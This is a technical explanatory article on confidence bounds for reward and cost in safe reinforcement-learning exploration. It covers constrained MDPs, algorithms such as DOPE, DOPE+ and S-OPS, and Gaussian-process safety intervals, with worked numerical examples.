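# Confidence bounds on reward and cost value functions for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

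## Reward, cost and what a confidence bound says about an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (a robot's position and speed, say), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many applications also need a second number, the cost, which measures harm or the use of a scarce resource. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping cost low while the agent is still learning and can only estimate the reward and cost of its actions. A confidence bound puts a margin around an estimate, so the agent can take the uncertainty into account when it chooses an action.

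In simulated navigation tasks, a typical case, the agent earns reward for approaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 when it hits an obstacle or enters a forbidden zone. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) sets the cost limit in such tasks at 10 per episode, where an episode is one run of at most 400 steps.

### The constrained problem

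The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return, the average sum of rewards that π collects over a run. J_c(π) is the same sum for costs, and d is the cost limit. Most papers also multiply a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that long sums stay finite.

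One could instead subtract the cost from the reward and drop the limit, but then a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) gives this as a reason for keeping reward and cost separate.

J_r and J_c describe whole policies. To judge a single action the agent needs the reward value Q_r(s,a) and the cost value Q_c(s,a): the expected future reward and cost of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The cost value obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

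Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ × E[Q_c(s′,a′)]

The first term is the immediate cost. The expectation E averages over the next state s′ and the action a′ that π chooses there. If an action costs 1 now and leads with equal chance to situations whose cost values are 4 and 8, then with γ = 0.9 its cost value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) defines the underlying operator for any fixed policy and any cost function. The equation lets an agent learn long-run costs from single steps, but it carries any error in the estimate at s′ back into the estimate at s.

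The equation holds for a fixed policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where picking the best action in each state is enough, its counterpart also yields the best policy, but this equation does not. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random. Suppose one option has reward 0 and cost 0, another has reward 100 and cost 20, and the limit is 10. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected reward of 50 at an expected cost of 10, while the only fixed choice within the limit gives no reward. The coin-toss policy satisfies the limit, even though half of its runs have a cost of 20, because the limit applies to expected cost.

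### From estimate to bound

The agent never observes Q_r or Q_c directly. It has estimates, and a common way to turn an estimate into bounds is

upper bound = estimate + β × uncertainty

lower bound = estimate − β × uncertainty

where β is the width multiplier. The simplest worked case is the bandit, a problem with a few options and no states. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) has the classic formula: over T rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the true mean of every option stays below its observed mean plus √(2 ln T / N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried that option. For rewards between 0 and 1 and T = 1,000, the margin is 0.53 after 50 tries and 0.26 after 200. Four times the data halves it.

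That margin shrinks because it measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. A small maze from McCarthy and colleagues shows both. A short path to the goal crosses a block where a guard appears in 15% of episodes; crossing costs 2 without the guard and 20 with him. A longer path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. A new agent does not know how often the guard appears. After 100 crossings the standard error of its average cost is about 0.64, and after 10,000 it is about 0.06. The agent can then estimate the true average of 4.7 quite precisely, but the next crossing will still cost either 2 or 20. Because Q_c is an average, even a very narrow confidence interval around it is compatible with very bad single runs.

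Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside an interval or on the correct side of a one-sided bound. Calibration is how closely a method's actual coverage matches its stated coverage. Suppose a method produces 1,000 upper bounds on cost at a stated level of 95%. If 950 hold, the method is well calibrated. If only 800 hold, the bounds are too low, and the agent takes risks that they don't reflect. If 999 hold, the bounds are probably looser than necessary, and the agent rejects acceptable actions. Coverage alone is not enough to judge a method, because an infinitely wide interval always contains the true value.

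Proofs usually need a stronger guarantee than an interval that holds in 95% of cases. Wendl and colleagues call a learned model of the environment well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie inside the model's intervals for every state and action in every episode so far. Here δ is the permitted chance that at least one interval fails. A thousand independent bounds that each hold 95% of the time will practically never all hold together. If we ensure that all thousand hold with 95% probability by simply adding their failure chances, each bound can have a failure chance of only 0.005%. The safety theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated, so it protects a real system only to the extent that this is true.

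Reward and cost each have an upper and a lower bound, and the favourable side lies at opposite ends.

| Bound | Side | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, reward | Optimistic | Picking what to try next: a high figure marks an option that is either good or poorly known |
| Lower, reward | Pessimistic | Crediting a policy only with reward that the data already support |
| Upper, cost | Pessimistic | Testing an action or policy against d before using it |
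| Lower, cost | Optimistic | Keeping an uncertain option open for exploration, or ruling out one that fails even on the kindest reading |

A common design uses the upper confidence bound for both reward and cost. *Safety by Design* (2026), which deals with bandits, explains that optimism about reward drives exploration, while pessimism about cost keeps the agent's estimate of the safe actions conservative. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses optimism and pessimism in much the same way. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent first explores among states that pass the pessimistic test until the widest confidence interval there is narrow enough, and only then plans with the upper reward bound.

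Wendl and colleagues also use a lower reward bound. In simulated training, they credit the agent with this bound when it hands control to a safe baseline policy, one known in advance to respect the limit. McCarthy and colleagues explore with the lower cost bound. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) computes optimistic and pessimistic estimates of both reward and cost from one set of plausible models.

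### Three actions and a limit of 10

Imagine a warehouse robot that must choose among three routes with d = 10, where cost counts near-collisions.

| Action | Cost interval | Reward estimate | Lower bound within 10? | Upper bound within 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [4, 8] | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| B | [6, 12] | 80 | Yes | No |
| C | [12, 16] | 60 | No | No |

Testing the upper bound instead of the lower one changes the result for B but not for A or C. A robot that tests the upper bound takes A and expects 50, while a robot that tests the lower bound takes B and expects 80.

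Suppose B's true cost is 7. The cautious robot needlessly gives up 30 units of reward on every run. Worse, because it never takes B, it gathers no direct evidence about B, and the interval stays at [6, 12] unless evidence comes from elsewhere. Now suppose the true cost is 11. The bold robot breaks the limit, but each run narrows the interval, and it stops taking B once the lower bound exceeds 10. Pessimistic mistakes can therefore last, while optimistic ones tend to correct themselves after some violations.

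Ignoring the interval amounts to setting the width multiplier to zero, so it isn't neutral either. If B's estimate is 9, the middle of its interval, a robot that compares only estimates with the limit chooses B.

The intervals cover only future cost. If d applies to a whole run, the agent has to add the cost it has already incurred, as Wendl and colleagues do before each action. If a robot has already incurred a cost of 3 when it reaches this choice, its total could reach 11 even with A, so no route passes the pessimistic test.

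### Four meanings of "safe"

The CMDP limits an average, and people who ask whether a system is safe often have something else in mind. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven formulations. For reading the literature on bounds, four broad meanings are enough, and the short path through the guarded maze gets a different verdict depending on which one applies:

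- **Expected cumulative cost below a limit.** The path averages 4.7 against a limit of 5, so it is safe.
- **Every single step below a limit.** If no step may cost more than 5, the path is unsafe, because meeting the guard costs 20 at once.
- **A small probability of failure.** The total exceeds 5 in 15% of runs. That is acceptable at a tolerance of 20% and unacceptable at 5%.
- **A limit on the worst cases.** The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 5% of runs the path costs 20, so it is unsafe.

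McCarthy and colleagues took an agent that met the limit only on average and trained it ten times at each of two guard probabilities. It settled on the short path in all 20 runs.

A bound on one of these quantities does not generally bound another, though some implications hold in one direction. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in such states. If that expected number is below 0.05, the failure probability is below 5%. But a low failure probability does not guarantee a low expected count. An agent that gets stuck in an unsafe zone for 400 steps in 5% of its runs has an expected count of 20. An expected count of 10 also gives no useful limit on the probability, which can never exceed 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also treats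 expected and probabilistic limits as not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost makes the expected limit imply the probabilistic one.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends CVaR limits for rare but severe outcomes, which a limit on failure probability alone can miss. For example, a policy with zero cost in 96% of runs and a cost of 1,000 in the other 4% satisfies a 5% limit on failure probability, but its average cost over the worst 5% of runs is 800.

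An average over starting states can also meet a cost limit that some of those states exceed, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) emphasises. If nine starting states have a cost value of 5 and one has a cost value of 50, the average is 9.5, which is within a limit of 10.

A CMDP does not guarantee that a cost limit holds at every step, so *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) imposes one at each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) converts a cumulative limit into a per-step limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 over 400 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025. If each unsafe event has a cost of 1, this rule forbids all unsafe events until ten steps remain, which is much stricter than allowing ten per run.

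In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study budgets that an agent must stay within at every moment, such as the fuel in a car's tank. They prove that policies optimal under an expected or probabilistic limit can exceed such a budget by any amount. Shrinking the budget to prevent this can sacrifice an arbitrarily large share of the reward.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) defines safety as a property of a policy, which is safe if its expected cumulative cost is within the limit. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which defines safety as being able to return to the starting state, shows why a single action can't be labelled safe or unsafe in itself. In its example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one can return with probability 0.8 and the other is certain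 to end in a trap. An upper bound on Q_c(s,a) likewise holds for action a followed by a particular policy, and no longer applies if the agent then follows a different one.

### Where optimism comes from

Favouring unfamiliar actions is an old idea in problems that have only a reward. Lai and Robbins used upper confidence bounds for bandits in 1985, and Sutton (1990) and Kaelbling (1993) brought similar exploration rules into reinforcement learning. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) justified the idea formally in *R-max*. Their agent assumes that every action it has not tried often enough gives the maximum possible reward, and plans accordingly. The resulting plan either does nearly as well as the best one or leads the agent to something unfamiliar, from which it learns.

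The argument holds only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz think their results matter mainly where every state remains reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems don't meet this condition, since a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it was. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the agent can neither neglect an untried action that may lead to paradise nor risk taking it, because it may also lead to disaster.

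An agent that applies optimism to cost without care assumes that untried actions have low cost. As Bura and colleagues explain, a standard optimistic algorithm searches all models that fit the data for the most favourable one and checks the cost limit inside that model, so the policy it selects can exceed the limit in the real environment. Efroni and colleagues accept such violations and prove that, for their best algorithms, the total overshoot grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes therefore brings at most about ten times the overshoot. This guarantee is much less reassuring when a violation is a crash than when it is a fine or a dropped call.

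Bura and colleagues instead add a penalty to the estimated cost, largest for the actions the agent has tried least. The penalty discourages the exploration that would shrink it, so they also add a bonus to the reward of those actions.

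## Bounds computed from visit counts

When a problem has finitely many states and actions, the agent can count its visits to each state-action pair, and standard statistical inequalities turn each count into a bound with a proven failure rate. Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), the algorithm in which Bura and colleagues combine a penalty on cost with a bonus on reward, works this way. Most later work either tightens DOPE's formulas or weakens the assumptions behind them.

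Learning runs for K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent does not know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities in advance. It chooses a policy before each episode, and the policy's expected cost must not exceed d in any episode, including the first. To make this possible, the agent starts with a safe baseline policy whose expected cost, d_b, it knows. The safety gap is Δ = d − d_b.

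### Widths for costs and transitions

For every combination of step, state and action, DOPE counts the visits n in earlier episodes. The average of the observed costs is the estimated cost, and the share of visits that led to state s′ is the estimated transition probability P̂(s′). The width around the estimated cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent observations can stray from the true mean:

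cost width = √(2 ln(6SAHK/δ) / n)

The product inside the logarithm grows with the number of bounds that have to hold at once.

One of the paper's test problems has three states, two actions, six steps per episode and a cost limit of 3. With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the width is about 5.9/√n. After 100 visits it is 0.59 per step, where each cost is between 0 and 1. Over six steps it adds up to 3.6, so every policy fails the test, even one whose observed costs were all zero. After 10,000 visits the width is 0.06 per step, or 0.36 per episode. But DOPE counts visits separately for each step of the episode, so a state-action pair reaches 10,000 visits only if the agent took that action in that state at that step in all 10,000 episodes.

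For the transition probabilities DOPE uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which also takes into account how much the observations vary:

transition width = √(4 P̂(1 − P̂) L / n) + 14L / (3n), with L = ln(2SAHK/δ)

P̂(1 − P̂) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with estimated probability P̂. It is largest when P̂ is one half and close to zero when P̂ is near 0 or 1. In the same example, after 10,000 visits, the width is 0.048 for a next state with P̂ = 0.5 and 0.016 for one with P̂ = 0.01. The second term allows for the possibility that the estimated variance is small only by chance. It shrinks faster than the first, but after 100 visits it is still 0.77 on its own, which barely constrains a probability.

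### From a transition error to a cost error

Both widths go into the pessimistic cost of an action:

pessimistic cost = estimated cost + cost width + H × (transition widths, summed over all next states)

The bound includes the factor H because an error in a transition probability affects the estimated cost of the rest of the episode. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the rest of the episode costs 0 from the first and 5 from the second. If the agent estimates the probability of reaching the second state as 10% when it is actually 15%, it underestimates the total cost by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. By the value difference lemma, when one set of transition probabilities replaces another, the change in a policy's total cost is exactly the sum, over the steps of the episode, of each change in probability times the cost still to come. The cost still to come is unknown, so DOPE uses its largest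 possible value, one unit for each of H steps.

This assumption makes the bounds much wider. In the three-state problem, every action has only one possible outcome, so the estimated probabilities are exact after a single visit and the variance term is zero. The remaining term still adds 0.14 per step after 10,000 visits, more than twice the cost width. After 100 visits it adds almost 14 per step, although the cost of a step is at most 1.

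*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also makes a small correction to the published formula, replacing H with 2H in the transition term. The true model and the model DOPE plans with each lie within one width of the estimate, so they can be two widths apart. Yu and colleagues also point out that part of the proof needs widths that never grow, but the Bernstein width can grow after a new visit if that visit raises the estimated probability of a rare next state. They fix this by using a slightly larger width that depends only on the visit count. Neither correction changes how DOPE's regret grows with the number of episodes, but the first roughly doubles the caution the proof requires.

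### The bonus and the safety gap

Bura and colleagues write the agent's objective as a second kind of cost, which DOPE minimises, so their exploration term appears with a minus sign. Restated for a reward, it is a bonus:

optimistic reward = estimated reward + (3H/Δ) × cost width + (H²/Δ) × (transition widths, summed over all next states)

Apart from the 3, this is the pessimistic penalty multiplied by H/Δ. The best policy usually fails the pessimistic test at first, and the bonus needs the H/Δ factor to make up for what the agent loses as a result.

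In the three-state problem, a baseline that costs 0.6 gives Δ = 2.4. If the best policy costs 3 and the agent's uncertainty adds a penalty of 0.6, its pessimistic cost is 3.6, so DOPE cannot choose it. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability 0.8 and the baseline with probability 0.2 would meet the cost limit of 3, since 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3 (ignoring the baseline's own penalty). But that mixture could lose as much as 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in reward. Its penalty is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a bonus of H/Δ = 6/2.4 = 2.5 times the penalty equals that maximum loss of 1.2.

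With a baseline that costs 2.7, the gap is only 0.3. The mixture can contain only one third of the best policy and may lose 4 units of reward. The multiplier needed is 20, which is again H/Δ. A baseline close to the limit therefore forces the agent to raise its reward estimates more for everything it knows poorly, and the regret includes a factor of 1/Δ.

### Why the chosen policy stays within the limit

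Before each episode, DOPE chooses a policy together with a transition model from within the transition widths. It picks the pair with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d. The freedom to choose the model is the second optimism in the algorithm's name. DOPE finds the pair by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of being in a given state at a given step, taking a given action and landing in a given next state. The three-state problem has 108 of these unknowns.

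Choosing a favourable model might seem to undo the pessimism, but the transition penalty covers the difference between that model and the real environment. As long as all the widths hold,

true cost ≤ cost in the chosen model + transition penalty

≤ estimated cost in the chosen model + cost widths + transition penalty

= pessimistic cost ≤ d

The first line is the value difference lemma, the second is Hoeffding's inequality, and the last is the condition under which DOPE selected the policy.

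Bura and colleagues allow a failure probability of 2δ for the transition widths and 2δ for the reward and cost widths. Another δ covers the case in which some pair receives far fewer visits than the agent's policies should have produced. Every policy in all K episodes therefore respects the limit with probability at least 1 − 5δ. Setting δ = 0.05 guarantees only 75%. A 95% guarantee requires δ = 0.01, which increases the cost width by less than 5% because the width depends on δ only through a logarithm. The guarantee covers expected cost, and Bura and colleagues warn that the system could still spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which in a power grid could be enough to trip the breakers.

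In the first episodes the widths are so large that no policy passes the test, not even the baseline, although the agent knows the baseline is safe. DOPE therefore runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, on the order of S²AH⁴/Δ². Halving the gap Δ makes this phase four times as long. In the three-state problem, if the cost estimates are exact and visits are evenly spread, the baseline's pessimistic cost falls to 3 after about 4,450 visits to each pair it uses, or about 8,300 with the factor 2H. Either count is a large part of a 10,000-episode run.

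The initial phase is useful even if the baseline never visits the states that matter for a high reward. By the end of it, the baseline passes the pessimistic test with a margin, so the agent can mix in a little of any other policy and still pass. Bura and colleagues show that after this phase some permitted policy reaches every state and action that the best policy uses.

An agent that must be safe from the first episode needs a head start, such as a known safe policy. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both respect the limit in every episode and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even in a bandit. Stradi and colleagues consider the assumption of a known safe policy mild because many applications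 have a "do-nothing" option that breaks no limit. This is plausible for an advertising budget, but less so for an aircraft already in flight.

### Three algorithms compared

OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, uses optimistic estimates but no pessimistic ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) added a cost penalty and a baseline phase to create OptPess-LP, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. DOPE followed a year later. The table gives the fastest-growing term of each proved bound after K episodes, omitting constants and logarithms.

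| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H² S √(AK) | H² S √(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | H³ S √(SAK) / Δ | 0 |
| DOPE | H³ S √(AK) / Δ | 0 |

(For OptCMDP the table follows Bura and colleagues. Liu and colleagues convert the original result differently and arrive at an extra factor of √S.)

All three bounds grow with the square root of K, so guaranteeing zero violation adds only a factor of H/Δ in DOPE's case. The bounds give little information about the actual regret in a small problem. In the three-state example with 10,000 episodes, DOPE's expression is about 38,000 before constants, while an agent that earned no reward could have a regret of at most 60,000.

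By the same measure, OptPess-LP is worse than DOPE by a factor of only √S, which is less than two with three states. In practice the difference is much greater, because OptPess-LP uses a single Hoeffding-type width for everything and multiplies it by 1 + HS, which is 19 here. After 10,000 visits, its penalty is about 0.84 per step and 5.1 per episode, compared with 0.2 and 1.2 for DOPE. OptPess-LP also runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls to halfway between d_b and d, which would take nearly 180,000 visits per pair with these numbers.

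Bura and colleagues ran all three algorithms in simulation and averaged the results over 20 random runs. They also tested AlwaysSafe, an earlier method that tightens the constraint by a rule of thumb and requires that the safety-related part of the problem be separable from the rest. Their baseline was the best policy under one fifth of the real limit.

In the three-state problem, the states form a circle. The agent can move to the next state at no cost, or stay put at a cost of 1 and add the state's number to its objective. (The paper calls this number a cost to minimise, but the limit matters only if it is a reward, because otherwise the agent would always move on.) OptCMDP had low regret but broke the limit by a large total amount. The other methods never broke it. OptPess-LP stayed with its baseline for a long time and built up high regret. AlwaysSafe's regret did not reach square-root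 growth within the episodes shown, and DOPE's reached it soonest among the safe methods.

The second test models streaming media from a wireless base station. A buffer holds up to 20 packets, and the agent tries to keep it from running empty. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which delivers one with probability 0.1. It may use the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The gap between the two pessimistic algorithms was wider than in the first test. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then began to approach square-root growth. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the test ended. OptCMDP learned fastest, but again violated the constraint substantially.

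Bura and colleagues also found that less conservative baselines gave moderately lower regret. This seems at odds with the factor 1/Δ in the theory, which implies that a baseline close to the limit should do worse. However, a less conservative baseline also collects more reward while it runs, and in runs of this length that may well be the stronger effect.

### A smaller factor for the horizon

The weakest step in DOPE's analysis is the assumption that the cost still to come is always H. Yu and colleagues replace this assumption in their DOPE+ algorithm. The true and estimated transition probabilities both sum to one, so if all possible next states had the same remaining cost, an error in the probabilities would not change the expected remaining cost. The effect of an error therefore depends on how much the remaining cost varies between the next states, and variance is the natural measure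 of this.

The variance at a single step can be as large as H², but the sum over all H steps is at most of order H² instead of H³, because the steps cannot all be that uncertain in the same episode. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole episode's cost, by a law of total variance applied step by step as in a Bellman equation, and a cost between 0 and H cannot have a variance above H². Yu and colleagues prove a bound of 2H² for the sum. The typical variance per step is therefore of order H instead of H², and its square root is of order √H instead of H.

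DOPE+ reduces the coefficient of the transition widths in the pessimistic cost from 2H to 8√H. This improves the regret bound to H^2.5 S √(AK) / Δ and shortens the baseline phase by a factor of H. There are still no violations, now with probability at least 1 − 14δ. No algorithm can improve on a regret of H^1.5 √(SAK), even on problems without constraints. If the safety gap Δ is a fixed fraction of H, the DOPE+ bound matches this limit in its dependence on H but is larger by a factor of √S.

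The new coefficient is smaller than the old one only for episodes of more than 16 steps. At H = 6, the episode length in Bura and colleagues' test, it is larger (about 20 versus 12). Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a modified version of the three-state problem with H = 30, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm broke the limit.

The theorem alone probably does not explain this result. The proved penalty has a further term in which a constant of 10,000 × H²S² is divided by the number of visits. For this test problem, that term exceeds 100,000 per step even after 200,000 visits, so an agent that used the penalty as written would never leave the baseline. The simulation presumably used smaller constants to achieve its gain.

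### Starting from a weaker baseline, or from none

DOPE and DOPE+ explore nothing new early on, because they run only the baseline until the widths have shrunk. S-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, avoids this delay by choosing at random between the baseline and a promising new policy. It computes an upper bound w on the new policy's expected cost. If w is above the limit d, it runs the baseline with probability (w − d)/(w − d_b) and the new policy otherwise. In the three-state problem, a completely unknown policy has w = 6, so with d = 3 and d_b = 0.6 the baseline runs in five out of nine episodes on average, and the expected cost is at most 3. The agent can therefore start to explore in the first episode. However, the limit holds only when the expected cost is averaged over the random choice. In the other four out of nine episodes, the agent follows a policy whose expected cost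 may be 6.

The algorithm also works when rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but it still performs worse when the safety gap is small. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, point out that the given baseline's gap may be much smaller than the largest gap any policy could achieve, which they call ρ. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a better baseline. It repeatedly computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the gap of the policy it has found. While collecting data, it uses the same kind of coin toss to stay within the limit. Once the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, the new policy has a gap of at least ρ/2 and replaces the baseline.

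The regret is √K/ρ + 1/(Δρ), counting only the gaps and the number of episodes K. The original gap Δ now affects only the second term, which does not grow with K. Zuo and Stradi prove that, in this setting, no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve the dependence on K, Δ and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. When the gap is small, the agent can choose untested actions only a small fraction of the time, so each episode yields little information about them, and better analysis of the data cannot make up for this.

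How much this helps depends on the baseline. In the three-state problem, a policy that always moves on has zero cost, so ρ = 3. Bura and colleagues' baseline has a gap of 2.4, which leaves little to gain. A baseline with an expected cost of 2.9 would have a gap of 0.1, and the leading term would shrink by a factor of about 30. However, the bound for MA-OPS grows with H³, compared with H^2.5 for DOPE+. For episodes of 30 steps, ignoring constants, MA-OPS has the smaller leading term only if ρ is more than about five times Δ.

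Several algorithms do not require a known baseline, but all of them allow some violations. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only a cost below the limit that some policy is known to achieve. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. That constant is of order H⁵S³A/Δ², or about 73,000 for the three-state problem, while an agent that incurred the highest possible cost in each of 10,000 episodes would overshoot by 30,000 in total. The bound therefore allows the algorithm to break the limit for a very long time. Total violation also lets episodes below the limit offset those above it. Stradi and colleagues object to this because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Their own algorithm without a known baseline, CV-OPS, has a constant bound on the total overshoot, with nothing subtracted for episodes below the limit.

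*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the assumption that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Regret and violation both grow with the square root of the number of episodes, the same rate as OptCMDP.

If only the final policy has to be safe, the agent can learn faster. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study how many episodes an agent needs to return a policy within ε of the best. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, the number is of order SAH³/ε², the same as for a problem with no limit. If it may not exceed the limit, the number rises to order SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²). In both cases the agent may break the limit while it learns. Their method optimistically subtracts the uncertainty from the cost, and in the strict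 case it compensates by planning against a limit somewhat below d.

The same paper explains where the extra factor of √S in DOPE's regret comes from. DOPE's proof adds up the transition errors over all next states and multiplies the sum by H. Sharper proofs for unconstrained problems rely on the best policy being the best choice from every step onwards, which may not hold under a cost limit. Liu, Li and Yang get around this by updating the transition model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and by replacing the constraint with a penalty on cost, so that the agent can again plan backwards from the last step. Their theorems don't establish whether the same techniques would work for an agent that has to be safe in every episode.

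All of these algorithms learn about each state and action separately, so 10,000 visits to one state do not narrow the bounds at its neighbour. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the guarantee of zero violation in every episode to problems where states share a linear structure, and its algorithm needs to run the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

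## Bounds that carry over to states not yet visited

In many problems neighbouring states are similar, so an agent can learn about a state without visiting it. A rover that has measured a gentle slope can expect not to find a cliff half a metre further on. To turn this expectation into a bound, the agent needs an assumption about how fast cost can change between states.

The simplest assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose L = 2 and the upper bound on cost at a visited state is 3. A state at distance 1 then has a cost of at most 5, and under a limit of 6 per step the agent may enter any state up to 1.5 away. If the cost can in fact change by 5 per unit, the state at distance 1 may have a cost of 8, which exceeds the limit, but the agent may still enter it.

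Most methods of this kind limit the cost of each step rather than the total over an episode. Many papers replace the cost with a safety score g(s), which must stay above a threshold h. Higher scores are safer, so the pessimistic bound on g is the lower bound.

### Gaussian process intervals

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function everywhere from noisy measurements at a few points. The user supplies a kernel k(s,s′), which sets how closely the model ties the value at s to the value at s′. A common kernel falls off with distance as exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the standard formulas for the mean and variance of the prediction at a state s:

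μ(s) = kᵀ (K + R²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s,s) − kᵀ (K + R²I)⁻¹ k

Here y lists the measurements and R is the standard deviation of their noise. The matrix K holds the kernel values between measured states, and the vector k holds those between s and each measured state. The confidence interval is μ(s) ± β × σ(s), where σ(s) is the posterior standard deviation and β is the width multiplier.

Take a length scale of 2 grid cells, k(s,s) = 1 and R = 0.1. The agent has made one measurement, a safety score of 2, and the threshold is 0. With β = 2 the intervals nearby are:

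| Distance in cells | Mean | Deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.48 | [0.79, 2.70] |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | [−0.39, 2.80] |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.99 | [−1.71, 2.25] |

The adjacent cell passes the pessimistic test even though the agent has never visited it, but the cell two steps away fails. Four steps away, the interval is almost as wide as it would be with no data.

The formula for σ²(s) does not include the measurements y, so the width of the interval depends on where the agent has measured, not on what it found. If the true function is much rougher than the kernel implies, σ(s) does not increase, and only a larger β can keep the interval valid.

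The size of β depends on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, each centred on some state. The norm grows with the weights required to build the function, so it measures how badly the function fits the kernel. With the kernel above, a function that equals 1 in two adjacent cells can have a norm as low as 1.03. A function that drops from 1 to −1 between the same two cells has a norm of at least 4.1, because building it requires large weights of opposite sign.

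If the norm is at most B, Berkenkamp and colleagues can use

β = B + 4R √(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The first term covers the error that would remain even if the measurements were almost free of noise, and the second covers the noise. Γ is the information capacity, the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about the function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals hold at every point and after every measurement. This result applies to any function whose norm is at most B, with no assumption about how likely different functions are.

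In the example, let Γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, which makes the second term 1.2. With B = 2, the multiplier is 3.2 and the lower bound in the adjacent cell is about 0.2, so the agent may go there. With B = 4, the multiplier is 5.2 and the lower bound falls to −0.7, so the agent has to stay put. Given the same measurement, whether the agent may move therefore depends on B, which users rarely know and have to guess or estimate from data.

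Many implementations fix β instead of computing it from the formula. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) does this, citing earlier work in which a constant was sufficient. Only tests can show whether a multiplier such as 2 achieves its stated coverage. The paper also takes the bounds for a new state directly from the Gaussian process, as in the table, without a separate Lipschitz constant.

### From safe settings to safe paths

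SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these intervals to tune a system without testing dangerous settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to several safety constraints at once and used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor drone.

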